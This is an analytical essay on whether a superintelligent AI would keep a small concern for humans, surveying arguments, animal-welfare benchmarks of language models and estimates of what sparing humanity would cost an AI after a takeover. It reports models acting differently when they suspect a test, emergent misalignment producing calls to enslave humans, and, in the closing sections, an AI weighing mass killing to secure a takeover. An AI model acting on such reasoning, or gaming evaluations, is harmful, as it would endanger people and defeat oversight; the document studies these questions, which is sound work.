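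Taken alone, imitation is the weakest of his causes. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that you don't have to get drunk to predict what drunk people will say. Likewise, a network can learn to predict what a kind person would write without becoming kind.

Feedback training might or might not turn that knowledge into a motive. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, also from the supplement, argues that gradient descent tends to settle on whatever mechanism most easily produces immediately useful behaviour. Squirrels, for example, evolved an instinct to hoard nuts because that was far easier for evolution to find than an ability to plan for winter. The easiest mechanism for a network might be to learn what raters like. But a pretrained network already contains a detailed model of kind people, and acting on that model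 might be easier still. To tell which mechanism a network had learned, researchers would have to find situations in which helping a weak party and pleasing a rater require different actions, and in which the AI has no reason to think anyone is checking.

### Genes and adjustable numbers

A human genome has about three billion DNA letters, which would fill roughly 750 megabytes, and much of it is repetitive. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion adjustable numbers. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, roughly a thousand times as much as the genome.

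Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this difference matters for kindness. Natural selection had to build a whole brain from a short set of instructions. Genes for real friendship were a simple way to make an ancestor look like a good friend, while a complete guide to when lying is safe wouldn't have fitted in those instructions. Gradient descent also favours simpler solutions to some extent, but it can store a vast number of separate conversational patterns, so a general motive that covers them all is less necessary. They conclude that even an AI trained in an imitation of tribal life wouldn't turn out like a human.

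Yudkowsky had made a related point to the blogger Scott Alexander in a chatroom conversation, *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*. One reader took him to mean that empathy happened to be an easy step for evolution at the time. The reader added that empathy might have lasted because strong automatic empathy may make a person a worse liar, so evolution couldn't easily improve both empathy and the ability to lie.

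Christiano doesn't think a shortage of space explains much. People easily distinguish kin from strangers and the powerful from the powerless, so human brains evidently had room for these distinctions, yet people still care a little about all of them. He grants that trained networks have flaws of their own, but he has seen no good argument that a genome's flaws lead to kindness and a network's don't. He also thinks that tiny amounts of kindness reduce fitness too little for selection to have removed them.

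Researchers could test this directly by training networks of very different sizes on the same cooperative tasks, then observing how they treat a party that can't reward them. If the small networks were kinder than the large ones, that would suggest that limited space helps produce kindness.

Other writers think evolution is the wrong comparison. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to using human evolution to predict how AIs gain abilities, because each generation of animals goes through many billions of learning steps in its lifetime. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he says that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't have rewarded them for caring about it. An AI, by contrast, encounters human values directly in its training. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient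 descent* compares training to a breeder choosing the traits he wants. Breeders who wanted friendly dogs mostly got them, but breeding also produced pugs that struggle to breathe.

If these critics are right, evolution is weaker evidence for both sides. Yudkowsky and Soares use it to argue that developers won't get what they train for, and Christiano uses it to argue that kindness can appear without anyone aiming at it. A reader who rejects condoms as evidence about AI should be careful about accepting nature reserves as evidence. The breeding comparison is still the more hopeful one, because developers are at least trying to make their AIs kind.

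### Training that continues as the system grows smart

Christiano found one of Yudkowsky's arguments compelling. Evolution shaped human feelings when humans were less intelligent than they later became. Kindness was a useful rule of thumb because they couldn't work out when selfishness would benefit them. By the time they could, there were few generations left for evolution to change them. If evolution had kept optimizing intelligent humans for long enough, they would eventually have become less kind. Developers, by contrast, do keep optimizing an AI as it becomes more intelligent.

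The same reasoning applies to honesty. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people had to seem honest in many situations before they were smart enough to know when a lie was safe, and that they did this by actually being honest. An AI that already knows when a lie is safe could seem honest without being honest.

Christiano doubts that this is enough to remove a small concern, because continued training removes a trait only if the trait lowers the score. Most programming problems give an AI no opportunity to be kind in a way that would lower its score. He agrees that if developers trained an AI for long enough on cases where kindness greatly lowered its score, it would stop being kind. Such cases might include simulated price wars, military exercises, or tasks that reward an agent for finishing quickly when the considerate course is to stop and ask somebody.

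So the argument depends on the training mix, which developers can change. Sutskever told Patel that companies have teams producing new problems for reinforcement learning, and that the teams often take inspiration from the tests they want the models to do well on. Training on these problems could penalize kindness even if nobody involved is hostile to it.

Researchers could also test this argument by saving copies of one model throughout its training and giving each copy the same choices, including some where a little kindness slightly reduces its reward. Yudkowsky's side would expect kindness to fall once the model can tell which choices affect its score. If kindness stayed level while the model became much more capable, his argument would be much weaker for that kind of training.

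### Preferences from the surroundings

Humans also pick up preferences from ideas they come across. Yudkowsky and Soares open a chapter of their book with aliens who care how many stones are in a nest, and they expect at least one reader to bring forty-one stones into the house to make a point. An AI's training text often mentions free people getting what they want. If AIs adopted preferences as readily as humans do, they might come to care a little about people being free and getting what they want.

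Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI training would produce a similar concern, because they suspect that the readiness to absorb culture is a human quirk. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks people absorb culture because inborn drives make them want to, and that they especially copy the habits of people they look up to. Training a network to predict text would not obviously give it a drive to seek anyone's approval.

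Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that exposure alone wouldn't be enough. The training text describes hell as well as heaven, so an AI that took up every idea in it would care about both. The AI would have to favour the things people speak of fondly. Feedback training might supply that bias, since raters tend to prefer answers that favour heaven.

Researchers should be able to test whether the quirk is only human. They could add documents to a model's training text that describe people being fond of some harmless, arbitrary thing, such as forty-one stones, and never reward the model for mentioning it. If the trained model gave up a little of something else to get the stones, Yudkowsky and Soares would be wrong about this, at least for language models. If it could describe the preference perfectly but never acted on it, that would support their view.

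### Shared circuits

Sutskever has suggested that training could lead to concern more directly. He thinks humans feel empathy for animals because "we model others with the same circuit that we use to model ourselves", which is the most efficient way to model them. An AI under similar pressure to be efficient might do the same, and might then care about other sentient beings as a by-product.

Yudkowsky and Soares give nearly the same account of humans but draw the opposite conclusion about AI. They argue that early humans could use their own brains to predict other people because their brains were alike. An AI has no toes or nerves that signal pain, so it can't start by imagining how its own stubbed toe would feel and has to learn what humans are like from scratch.

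The order in which a language model is trained may weaken this objection. The network first learns to represent people in pretraining, and developers then train it to play one character, the helpful assistant. That character may be built partly from what the network learned about humans. The circuits for self and others could then be shared after all, though the model would be using its representation of people to represent itself, the reverse of what humans do.

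Shared circuits might still not produce concern. Byrnes argues in *Against empathy-by-default* that "me being happy" and "someone else being happy" are not very similar situations, and that brains easily attach different feelings to situations that have something in common. A man without empathy who sees someone get punched may briefly think of being punched himself, then notice that it doesn't hurt and carry on. One commenter sympathetic to the hopeful view accepted that a learning system might confuse the two cases at first but would separate them as it got more information. He added that territorial mammals have much the same kind of brain but don't show general empathy.

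Sutskever's own remarks about emotion raise a further doubt. He told Patel about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man could still solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever thought this suggested that emotions built in by evolution steer human choices, and he wasn't sure that pretraining would supply an equivalent. If minding another's pain depends on those emotions, an AI could have the shared circuit and recognize that someone is in pain without minding it.

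Researchers can look for shared circuits inside a network by comparing its activity when it represents harm to itself and harm to others. Overlap alone would prove little, for the reason Byrnes gives. To support Sutskever's argument, they would need to find that disabling the shared part made the AI less willing to help others but no worse at predicting what they feel.

### Byrnes's case for ruthlessness

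Byrnes makes the most pessimistic argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He writes it as a dialogue with an optimist, who points out that almost none of the minds we have seen, human or AI, are ruthless sociopaths.

Byrnes replies that he thinks only two things could, in practice, explain how an AI does something very impressive, such as running an innovative company for years or inventing a new branch of science. One is imitation, in which the AI does what a skilled human would do. The other is what he calls consequentialism, in which the AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them.

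This kind of search uses any means that work, unless someone has found a way to prevent it. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a reason to drug the human by force, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". Byrnes says that people who built such systems before language models became dominant will confirm this from experience. Humans also search for ways to fulfil their desires, but evolution gave them social instincts, and he believes nobody yet knows how to give an AI anything equivalent.

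Byrnes accepts that today's language models aren't ruthless by default. In his view, they get their abilities almost entirely from imitating people, most of whom aren't ruthless either. But he thinks imitation can't lead to superintelligence. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for thousands of years and asks whether they would build a new civilization's worth of science, as humans did with no outside help. To do that, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that only consequentialism could do this reliably, and that over the centuries it would dilute whatever the models had learned from human text. He expects developers either to modify language models to work this way or to replace them with something that does, and he expects ruthlessness in both cases.

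A commenter objected that humans are consequentialists who invent things without being ruthless, so a good enough imitation of humans might do the same. Byrnes answered that a language model can imitate Joe today, and can imitate Joe after a month of studying a new field of mathematics, but can't imitate how Joe changes during that month, at least not well enough to carry over to an unfamiliar subject. The commenter also noted that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training. Sutskever had heard by late 2025 that companies were using more computing power on it than on pretraining. This shift weakens Byrnes's claim that abilities come almost entirely from imitation, but it doesn't help the case for optimism, because Byrnes expects reinforcement learning to produce the ruthlessness.

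The weaker part of Byrnes's argument is the step from consequentialism to having no concern at all. Consequentialism in his sense describes how an agent pursues its goals and doesn't specify what they are. The people who saved the bison searched for actions that would work, and one of their goals was for bison to survive. An AI that kept a small concern from its early training could pursue it as efficiently as its other goals. Byrnes gives good reasons to think that reinforcement learning alone wouldn't create such a concern, but less reason to think it would erase an existing one, except over the very long run in the sealed world.

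Developers could test a small version of that scenario now. They could take several copies of one pretrained model, give each a different amount of task training with no new human text, and measure how much each copy will give up for a weak party when no grader rewards the sacrifice. A steady decline towards zero with more training would support Byrnes. If the concern levelled off above zero while the models went on discovering new things, he would have to explain why it should disappear later.

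## What do current AI models show about concern for humans and animals?

Developers train language models to be helpful and harmless to people, so a model that treats its users well mostly shows that the training worked. How a model treats animals is a better test of whether concern can arise without anyone intending it, because animals don't rate the model's answers and developers have given them little attention. However, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models includes non-human welfare in a long list of things to weigh. Researchers first asked models about animals, and later gave the models tasks in which harming an animal was convenient.

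### What models say about animals

In *What do large language models say about animals?*, Kanepajs and colleagues (2025) built the Animal Harm Benchmark from Reddit questions and questions they generated. Language models graded whether each answer was likely to increase or reduce harm to animals. The scores differed between models and between kinds of animal.

In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) showed 17 models 1,003 statements by people enjoying some use of animals, such as a new pigskin jacket. The models labeled 86% of the statements speciesist but called only 34% morally wrong. They called statements about fur wrong more often (49%) than statements about meat (28%), much as people in Western countries do. Another test asked four models to continue a sentence about killing, processing or eating an animal. They complied 59% of the time for pigs, cows and chickens,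 but refused 95% of the time for cats, dogs and dolphins.

Seven models also took tests that psychologists had given to people. On a seven-point scale of speciesism, they scored between 1.8 and 3.3, below the American average of about 3.6. But in Wilks and Caviola's sinking-boat choices, the models nearly always saved one person over 100 dogs or pigs, favouring humans even more strongly than the adults in that study had.

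The models may put humans first because humans are more intelligent. When a human and a chimpanzee of equal mental ability were both dying, none of the models preferred either. When the chimpanzee was more intelligent, five of the seven models chose it. If models rank lives by intelligence, they would not put humans first over something more intelligent. Jotautaitė and colleagues call this reading tentative, since the questions drew attention to intelligence and the models had probably seen the questionnaires in training.

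### When the harm is convenient

Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, had ten models book outings for enthusiastic customers. In one of the 13 scenarios, a customer wants an authentic spectacle in Seville, and the listings include a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, and five outings that harm no animals. Picking at random across all the scenarios would avoid the harmful outings 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models did so between 19% and 40% of the time.

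Comparing the models' scores with chance is unfair because the researchers wrote the harmful option to be the best match for the request. A low score could mean the model was following the request rather than lacking concern for animals. When the instructions described the travel company as one that cares about animals, every model scored higher, by 17 to 77 percentage points. The models also tended to avoid activities with well-publicized cruelty, so they may partly have learned which activities people criticize.

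*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring a small concern by testing whether models would use extra fuel to spare an animal. Each model directs two tractors harvesting corn. When an animal blocks the way, the tractor stops and the model decides whether to drive over the animal, which carries no penalty, or go around. Going around usually takes 2 extra units of fuel, though about a fifth of detours take none. The tank holds about 200 units, enough to finish the harvest without hitting anything.

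In one version, the instructions said the team would be scored on crops, teamwork and morality, but didn't define morality. The other version didn't mention morality. Both told the models to act as though the shift were real. Nine models each played 30 games of each version. Hitting a rock would have damaged the tractor, and all nine models steered around nearly every rock, so they understood the controls.

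| Model | Animals driven over, morality mentioned | Hay bales driven over, morality mentioned | Animals driven over, morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 70% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 1% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 95% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 97% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | 100% | not comparable |
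| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 100% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 99% | 98.8% |

When the instructions mentioned morality, most of the models used extra fuel to spare animals. Most also drove freely over hay bales, so they weren't just being careful. Sonnet 5's concern for animals seemed limited, since it drove over 17% of them when a detour used 1 extra unit of fuel and 39% when it used 8.

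When the instructions didn't mention morality, three models drove over every animal they met, presumably including those they could have avoided without giving anything up. Of all the results in these studies, this is the strongest evidence against the hope that advanced AI would keep a small concern for humans, because even a tiny concern should be enough to make an agent take a detour that sacrifices nothing. DeepSeek's written reasoning included the words "there's no downside to driving over the pig".

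Many of the models called the farm a game or a simulation in their reasoning, but Brazilek and colleagues found that such remarks didn't predict which models spared animals. This weakens one possible defense of the models, that harming animals in what they knew was a game doesn't show a lack of concern, since plenty of kind people run over pedestrians in video games.

The concern that did appear depended heavily on wording and setup, which nobody would be around to get right after a takeover. Deleting four points about how the tractor works, none of which mentioned animals, cut the rate of concern from 18% to 3% for Sonnet 5 and from 39% to 4% for Gemini. Switching off Haiku's written reasoning raised its rate from 4.5% to 94%.

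All nine models also drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, and over boars more often than pigs. The researchers suspect that the models were partly protecting the farmer's property, although the models may have treated some of the wild species as pests. Both explanations are worrying, because humans would be more like the boars than the pigs to a superintelligence that had no use for them.

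### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to work out how much models value different things, human lives included. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty, and made them choose one of each pair. They then gave every outcome *x* an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), chosen so that this formula matched the models' choices as closely as possible:

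P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in utility into a probability. The formula fitted larger models better, and the largest almost never preferred A to B and B to C but C to A.

To compare quantities, the researchers fitted a curve for each good:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

They then looked for the amounts at which two goods had equal utility. On this measure, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. The curve also implies that saving 20 people instead of 10 adds as much utility as saving two million instead of one million, which resembles human insensitivity to scope.

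*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that the main findings did not replicate when a model could also answer that it was indifferent. This is a serious objection to the claim about Japanese and American lives, because without that option a model with no preference still has to pick A or B. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also warns that forcing a choice between two options makes answers very sensitive to framing.

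In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make similar choices, either with no task or while supposedly writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. The broad order of preferences hardly changed across these five settings, but rankings within the human life and animal categories were among the least stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the settings was 2.47 times the lowest. For one pair in twenty, the highest was at least about 38 times the lowest.

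Swings that large make it hard to attribute any one exchange rate to a model. They matter less for the argument from animals, where the two sides disagree about whether an AI's concern for humans would be a millionth of its total concern or zero.

A more basic problem is that a model gives up nothing by choosing an answer. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether seven models would work harder for outcomes they claimed to prefer. The models wrote essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a fictional competition. If an entry won, the sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving the lives of particular animals or of people from particular countries.

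Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the models' favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the preferred version 77% of the time, so they could have done better. The models' preferences were consistent but had no visible effect on their effort.

When winning would fund something harmful, however, the judges preferred the models' work over work done with no outcome attached only 40.5% of the time. Developers had probably trained the models against such causes, so this is better evidence that training can instil an aversion to doing harm than that such an aversion appears by accident.

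### How easily training changes a model's concern

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a little extra training (fine-tuning) on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The examples had nothing to do with ethics, yet the model gave malicious advice in unrelated conversations and sometimes wrote that AIs should enslave humans. The effect largely disappeared when users in the training examples asked for flawed code for an innocent reason, such as a computer security class.

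If training on some bad code can dislodge a model's concern for humans, that concern is not very deep. But the experiment also suggests that a model's traits are linked, so that training on one changes the others, which could help as well as harm.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on a few thousand invented documents that treated animal welfare as a normal part of good practice. The documents never mentioned compassion for humans, but the model's answers about humans were also more compassionate than those of a model trained on documents about urban density. The difference remained after further training on ordinary instructions.

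The concern for animals did not last as well. Brazilek and Tidmarsh measured it with ANIMA, which *Assert, don't describe* (2026) says is the new name for the Animal Harm Benchmark. The model scored 77% after training on the documents, while a version trained on questions and compassionate answers scored 40%. The first model's score fell to 48% after 2,500 examples of unrelated training, and both models scored about 52% after 5,000.

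Byrnes predicts that further training will dilute whatever kindness a model learned from human text. The drop from 77% fits that prediction, but the levelling off afterwards does not. Both results are weak evidence about frontier models, because this model was far smaller and its later training was short and not the kind that worries Byrnes.

### Models that suspect a test

Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that models can often tell when someone is testing them. Jotautaitė and colleagues warn that newer models might recognize a test and give less speciesist answers than they would in ordinary use. Good behaviour in a test could therefore come from concern for humans or animals, or from knowing what examiners like.

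On the HarvestBench farm, telling Sonnet 5 that the shift was an evaluation cut the share of animals it drove over from 19% to 10%, while Haiku's share hardly changed. Telling the models that their treatment of animals would count towards the score brought both below 1%, which shows that they could have spared nearly every animal all along.

Suspicion of being tested is a poor explanation for bad results, though, because a model putting on good behavior for a test would not book the bullfight. Brazilek and colleagues checked 3,120 transcripts from their travel agency test and found no sign that awareness of being tested had affected the bookings, but this check could only detect suspicions that the models wrote down.

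### Acting nice 95 percent of the time

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against reasoning that an AI which acts nice 95% of the time is 95% nice, and so would give humanity a decent share of the future. They argue that an AI can act nice for many reasons, and that most of them wouldn't make it keep people alive and well once it could reshape the world. They say its behaviour in training reveals little about what it would do when it was much smarter and had far more options.

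In the farm game, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol both spared more than 99% of the animals when the instructions mentioned morality. But Terra flattened most of the hay bales, while Sol went around nearly all of them, often explaining that it was avoiding damage to them. Sol may therefore have cared no more about a pig than about a bale, so the similar results for animals don't show that the two models cared equally about pigs.

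Good behaviour is some evidence of what training instils, because we would expect more of it from an AI that cares than from one that doesn't. The strength of that evidence depends on how differently the two would behave. Suppose a caring model would treat its users well 95% of the time and an uncaring one, trained to please, would do so 94% of the time. Seeing a model treat a user well then multiplies the odds that it cares by 0.95/0.94, or about 1.01, which barely changes them. But if a caring model would make some unrewarded sacrifice half the time and an uncaring one only 5% of the time, seeing the sacrifice multiplies the odds by ten.

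Most of the good behaviour people see from chatbots is of the first kind. The version of the farm game that doesn't mention morality is closer to the second, and the models did badly in it. This should lower confidence that today's training gives models a concern they act on without prompting.

But the warning from Yudkowsky and Soares applies to bad behaviour as well. If sparing pigs in a simple game reveals little about what a superintelligence would do, then running them over also reveals little. The instructions that mentioned morality never defined it or asked the models to be kind to animals. Most of the models worked out that a moral driver would go around the pig, and gave something up to do so. GPT-4o mini drove over the pigs when given the same instructions, so being able to follow the game isn't enough to make a model avoid them. The models that avoided the pigs must have learned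 at least that animals matter morally, and that this can be a reason to give something up.

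## How much concern would be enough to keep humans alive?

In the farm game, going around an animal usually took about 1% of a tank of fuel. A superintelligence would probably give up a far smaller share of its resources by leaving humans alive. Both sides of the debate think this share is tiny, but they disagree about whether a tiny concern would then be enough to keep humans alive. That depends on how an AI weighs one preference against another.

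### What sparing humans would cost

Suppose an AI stayed in the solar system and enclosed the Sun to collect its light. If it left a gap for Earth, it would lose only the light that falls on Earth. Earth is a disc of radius *R* (6,400 km) as the Sun sees it, and at Earth's distance *d* (150 million km) the light has spread over a whole sphere, so the share is

π*R*² / 4π*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky points out that human bodies need much less than that. A body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion of them use 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

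An AI that wanted to settle other galaxies would care more about time, because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are still reachable and that this region loses one part in five billion of its volume each year, or about three galaxies. A one-month delay would therefore lose the AI about one part in 60 billion of what it could reach. An AI willing to give up a billionth could wait five years, and one willing to give up a trillionth could wait about two days.

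Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, estimated in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that keeping people physically alive would probably slow an AI's industrial growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI could build at full speed until it had the industry to make shelters, slow down while it moved people into them, and then return to full speed. Leaving the Earth habitable would delay it longer, since it would have to do more of its building in space, but Greenblatt still expects the AI to give up less than a billionth of its long-run resources. Preserving people as uploads, which are brain scans that run as software, might take only about a trillionth. Once the AI had spread to other stars, giving humans a whole star would take a tiny share of its resources.

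Christiano made a similar guess in 2023, under *But why would the AI kill us?* He expected a delay closer to a month than a year, and thought that people who expect AI to advance much faster than he does should expect a delay of hours or days.

All these figures are guesses, because nobody has built industry of this kind. But the conclusion would hold even if they were badly wrong. Even with a delay of 50 years, a patient AI would lose only one part in 100 million.

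### Seventy-seven dollars

Some people who want faster AI development argue that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky replied with a comparison to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, who had about $170 billion. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, and the same share of Arnault's wealth is about $77. Yudkowsky's point was that Arnault won't necessarily give you $77 just because he would hardly miss it.

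Yudkowsky meant the Arnault comparison to show only that wealth alone doesn't make anyone generous. He agrees that Arnault, with $170 billion, could spend $77 on an expensive cookie, but says that whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Yudkowsky argues separately that an AI would have no wish to keep humans alive. He adds that if developers could make an AI care about humans, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, since 800 gigawatts would be enough.

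Several readers objected that Arnault does give to charity. One put the total at around $100 million, which is 1.3 million times $77. It would therefore have been correct to guess that someone so rich would spare a little for other people. Another reader thought Arnault would probably pay $77 to stop a harmless alien species from going extinct, which is closer to what humans would be asking of an AI. Yudkowsky had anticipated the objection about charity in an earlier version of his argument, which used Bill Gates as the example. He argued that Gates gives a great deal to charity, but he chooses the causes, and you are probably not one of them.

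The essayist Gwern argued that humans would be one claimant among a vast number, including other species and every obsolete AI, and he saw nothing that made humans special. He imagined people begging a future AI, GPT-100, to spare the Earth. It answers that if it gave them an Earth, all the GPT-99s would want one too.

Gwern's objection matters less the more the AI gives away in total. If every claimant asked for as much as Earth's sunlight, an AI that gave away the same share of its wealth as Arnault could satisfy about 1.3 million of them, while an AI that gave away a billionth could satisfy two. The objection is therefore a serious problem if the AI's concern is only just enough to spare humans, and a much smaller one if its concern is like the one behind human spending on nature, which is hundreds of millionths of world output.

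Humans might also have priority over other beings an AI could care about. Readers replied to Gwern that humans made AI possible. They also argued that because humans already exist, an AI has to decide what happens to them, but it doesn't have to create new beings with claims on its concern. The kindness Christiano describes covers only weak agents who already exist, which excludes an endless list of hypothetical beings but not the GPT-99s.

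### How a weight becomes a share

An AI would give a billionth of its resources to a preference with a weight of one billionth only if it had a particular kind of diminishing returns, in which each further unit of a good is worth less to it than the last.

Suppose an AI gives humans a share *x* of its resources and uses the rest for everything else it wants. Its concern for humans has weight *w*, and its other preferences together have weight 1 − *w*. If the value of resources rises with their logarithm, so that each doubling is worth the same, the AI maximizes

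*w* ln *x* + (1 − *w*) ln(1 − *x*)

At the best split, moving a little more to humans gains exactly as much as it loses:

*w* / *x* = (1 − *w*) / (1 − *x*), which gives *x* = *w*

A weight of one billionth then gives humans a billionth of the resources, about 60 times what a month's delay would lose. The formula is favorable to humans, though, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an AI that followed it would never leave them with nothing, however little it cared about them.

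Under linear returns, every unit is worth as much as the one before, and the AI maximizes

*wx* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *x*)

If *w* is the weight the AI places on humans, each unit it moves to them gains *w* and loses 1 − *w*. When *w* is below one half, the AI does best by giving humans nothing, so they get no more from a weight of 49% than from a weight of zero.

A commenter who disagreed with Greenblatt thought that a small preference does nothing by default, and that it would make a difference only if the AI had some extra feature, such as diminishing returns or a taste for variety. If he valued peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, he would spend his whole fruit budget on peaches rather than put 1% of it toward apples. A galaxy may be a tiny fraction of what an AI could reach, but it still contains about a hundred billion stars, and an AI with linear returns would value them as much as the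 first hundred billion.

The linear model treats concern for humans as a wish to give them more and more resources. An AI might instead dislike killing people and count each death as a fixed loss. A reader of the Redwood Research notes gave the example of an AI that loses 1 unit for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses. This AI would lose eight billion units by killing eight billion people, as much as it would gain from using eight million stars.

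Human lives are worth about eight million stars to this AI, so it would give up one star to save them. But eight million is a tiny fraction of the stars it could reach. *A Map of the Universe*, by Gott, Jurić and colleagues, estimates how densely stars fill space and how far a signal sent today could ever travel, and these figures together imply about 2 × 10²¹ reachable stars. A billionth of that is two trillion stars, 250,000 times what the lives are worth to this AI, so it would not give up even that share to save them.

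The reader thought such an AI would slow its industrial expansion to keep people alive. At Ord's rate of loss, it would accept a delay of only about ten minutes.

| What the AI gives up to spare everyone | Stars lost | Units lost | Units lost by killing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun | 1 | 1,000 | 8 billion |
| Ten minutes | about 8 million | about 8 billion | 8 billion |
| One month | about 33 billion | about 33 trillion | 8 billion |
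| One year | about 400 billion | about 400 trillion | 8 billion |

A month's delay would lose the AI about four stars per person. An AI that assigned a fixed penalty to each human death would wait that long only if the penalty outweighed the value of four stars. The same penalty would protect everyone from an AI that expected never to leave the solar system. Describing the loss as "a sixtieth of a billionth" can therefore mislead, because this kind of AI would decide based on the number of stars lost.

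Greenblatt answered that by caring slightly he means that an AI would actually give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources, however large they turned out to be. He thinks people often care in this way, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critic agreed that people behave like this but thought it a poor description of an AI shaped by reinforcement learning.

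The conclusion follows from Greenblatt's definition, but this leaves open whether training would produce a concern that grows with the AI's wealth. Nearly all the evidence on that comes from humans, who have never had to give up resources on the scale of a galaxy to spare a weaker species.

Yudkowsky has an argument that favours the linear side. If training gave an AI a hundred different drives, he thinks at least one of them could probably always use a little more energy. Suppose its concern for humans had logarithmic returns and one other drive had linear returns. If humans receive an amount *h* out of a total *T*, and *v* is what each unit is worth to the other drive, the AI maximizes

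*w* ln *h* + *v*(*T* − *h*)

The best amount is *h* = *w*/*v*, which doesn't depend on *T*, so humans would get the same amount whether the AI owned one galaxy or a billion. One star would be enough for humans to live very comfortably, but the AI would lose more than that from even a second's delay.

### Impatience and neglect

How much an AI would lose by a delay also depends on how patient it is. Ord's figure holds only if a galaxy settled later is worth as much as one settled now. An AI that discounted the future by 1% a year would lose about 0.08% of the value of everything by waiting a month, 50 million times as much as a perfectly patient AI would lose. Even a discount rate of about 0.001% a year would raise the loss from a month's delay to one part in a million.

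Greenblatt lists an AI's impatience first among the reasons a small concern for humans might not be enough to keep them alive. He adds that impatience would make a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI has less to gain from the distant future and more reason to accept a deal with humans now. A delay might also put competing AIs at too great a disadvantage, even if it would hardly matter to a single AI in control.

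An AI might also care a little about humans but never act on it. Greenblatt notes that people and organizations are bad at carrying out very small priorities that take few resources but are unrelated to their other work. For example, a company might sincerely prefer not to flood a badger sett but flood it anyway because no one was assigned to check for badgers. He thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better than people at acting on such priorities, and he considers neglect plausible but unlikely.

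The commenter who wrote about peaches also argued that an AI that chooses with some randomness might choose to preserve Earth if it had to make one quick choice, but that a plan with many steps gives it many chances to switch to something it likes better. If it had a 90% chance of sticking with Earth at each of 100 steps, Earth would survive the whole plan about three times in 100,000. A model's answer to a single question about its preferences may therefore be a poor guide to what it would do over a long project.

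### Killing people to win

All these are losses for an AI that already has secure control. During a takeover, the AI would be weighing human lives against its chance of winning, which is much more to lose than a month's delay.

Suppose killing most people would raise an AI's chance of success from 98% to 99%. The AI would then expect to gain about 1% of everything it hopes to own. If it were willing to give up only a billionth of its resources to keep humans alive, that concern would be ten million times too weak to prevent the killing. Greenblatt counts anything above a thousandth as a large motivation to keep humans alive, but even a thousandth would be too little here.

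So survival during the takeover depends mostly on whether mass killing would help the AI. Greenblatt thinks this is unclear, because killing many people early could provoke a stronger response and an AI might need human allies for a time. He also notes that human coups tend to kill a small part of the population. A commenter objected that coup leaders want a population to rule and an AI wouldn't. Greenblatt replied that rulers of countries that depend on mineral wealth need very few of their citizens, and he still thinks a bloodless coup is often the best strategy for its leaders.

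Another commenter expected a rogue AI to start a nuclear war, because the weapons already exist and harm people more than machines. Greenblatt guessed that even a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity. The survivors' fate would then depend on what the AI wanted.

### Payment by third parties

An AI that cared nothing for humans might still keep them alive if someone else offered it something in return. A farmer with no interest in owls may leave their wood standing because a charity pays him to. This reason for hope is separate from the argument about animals, which concerns what the AI itself cares about. But how humans have treated animals and weaker beings is also evidence on whether anyone would want to make the AI such an offer.

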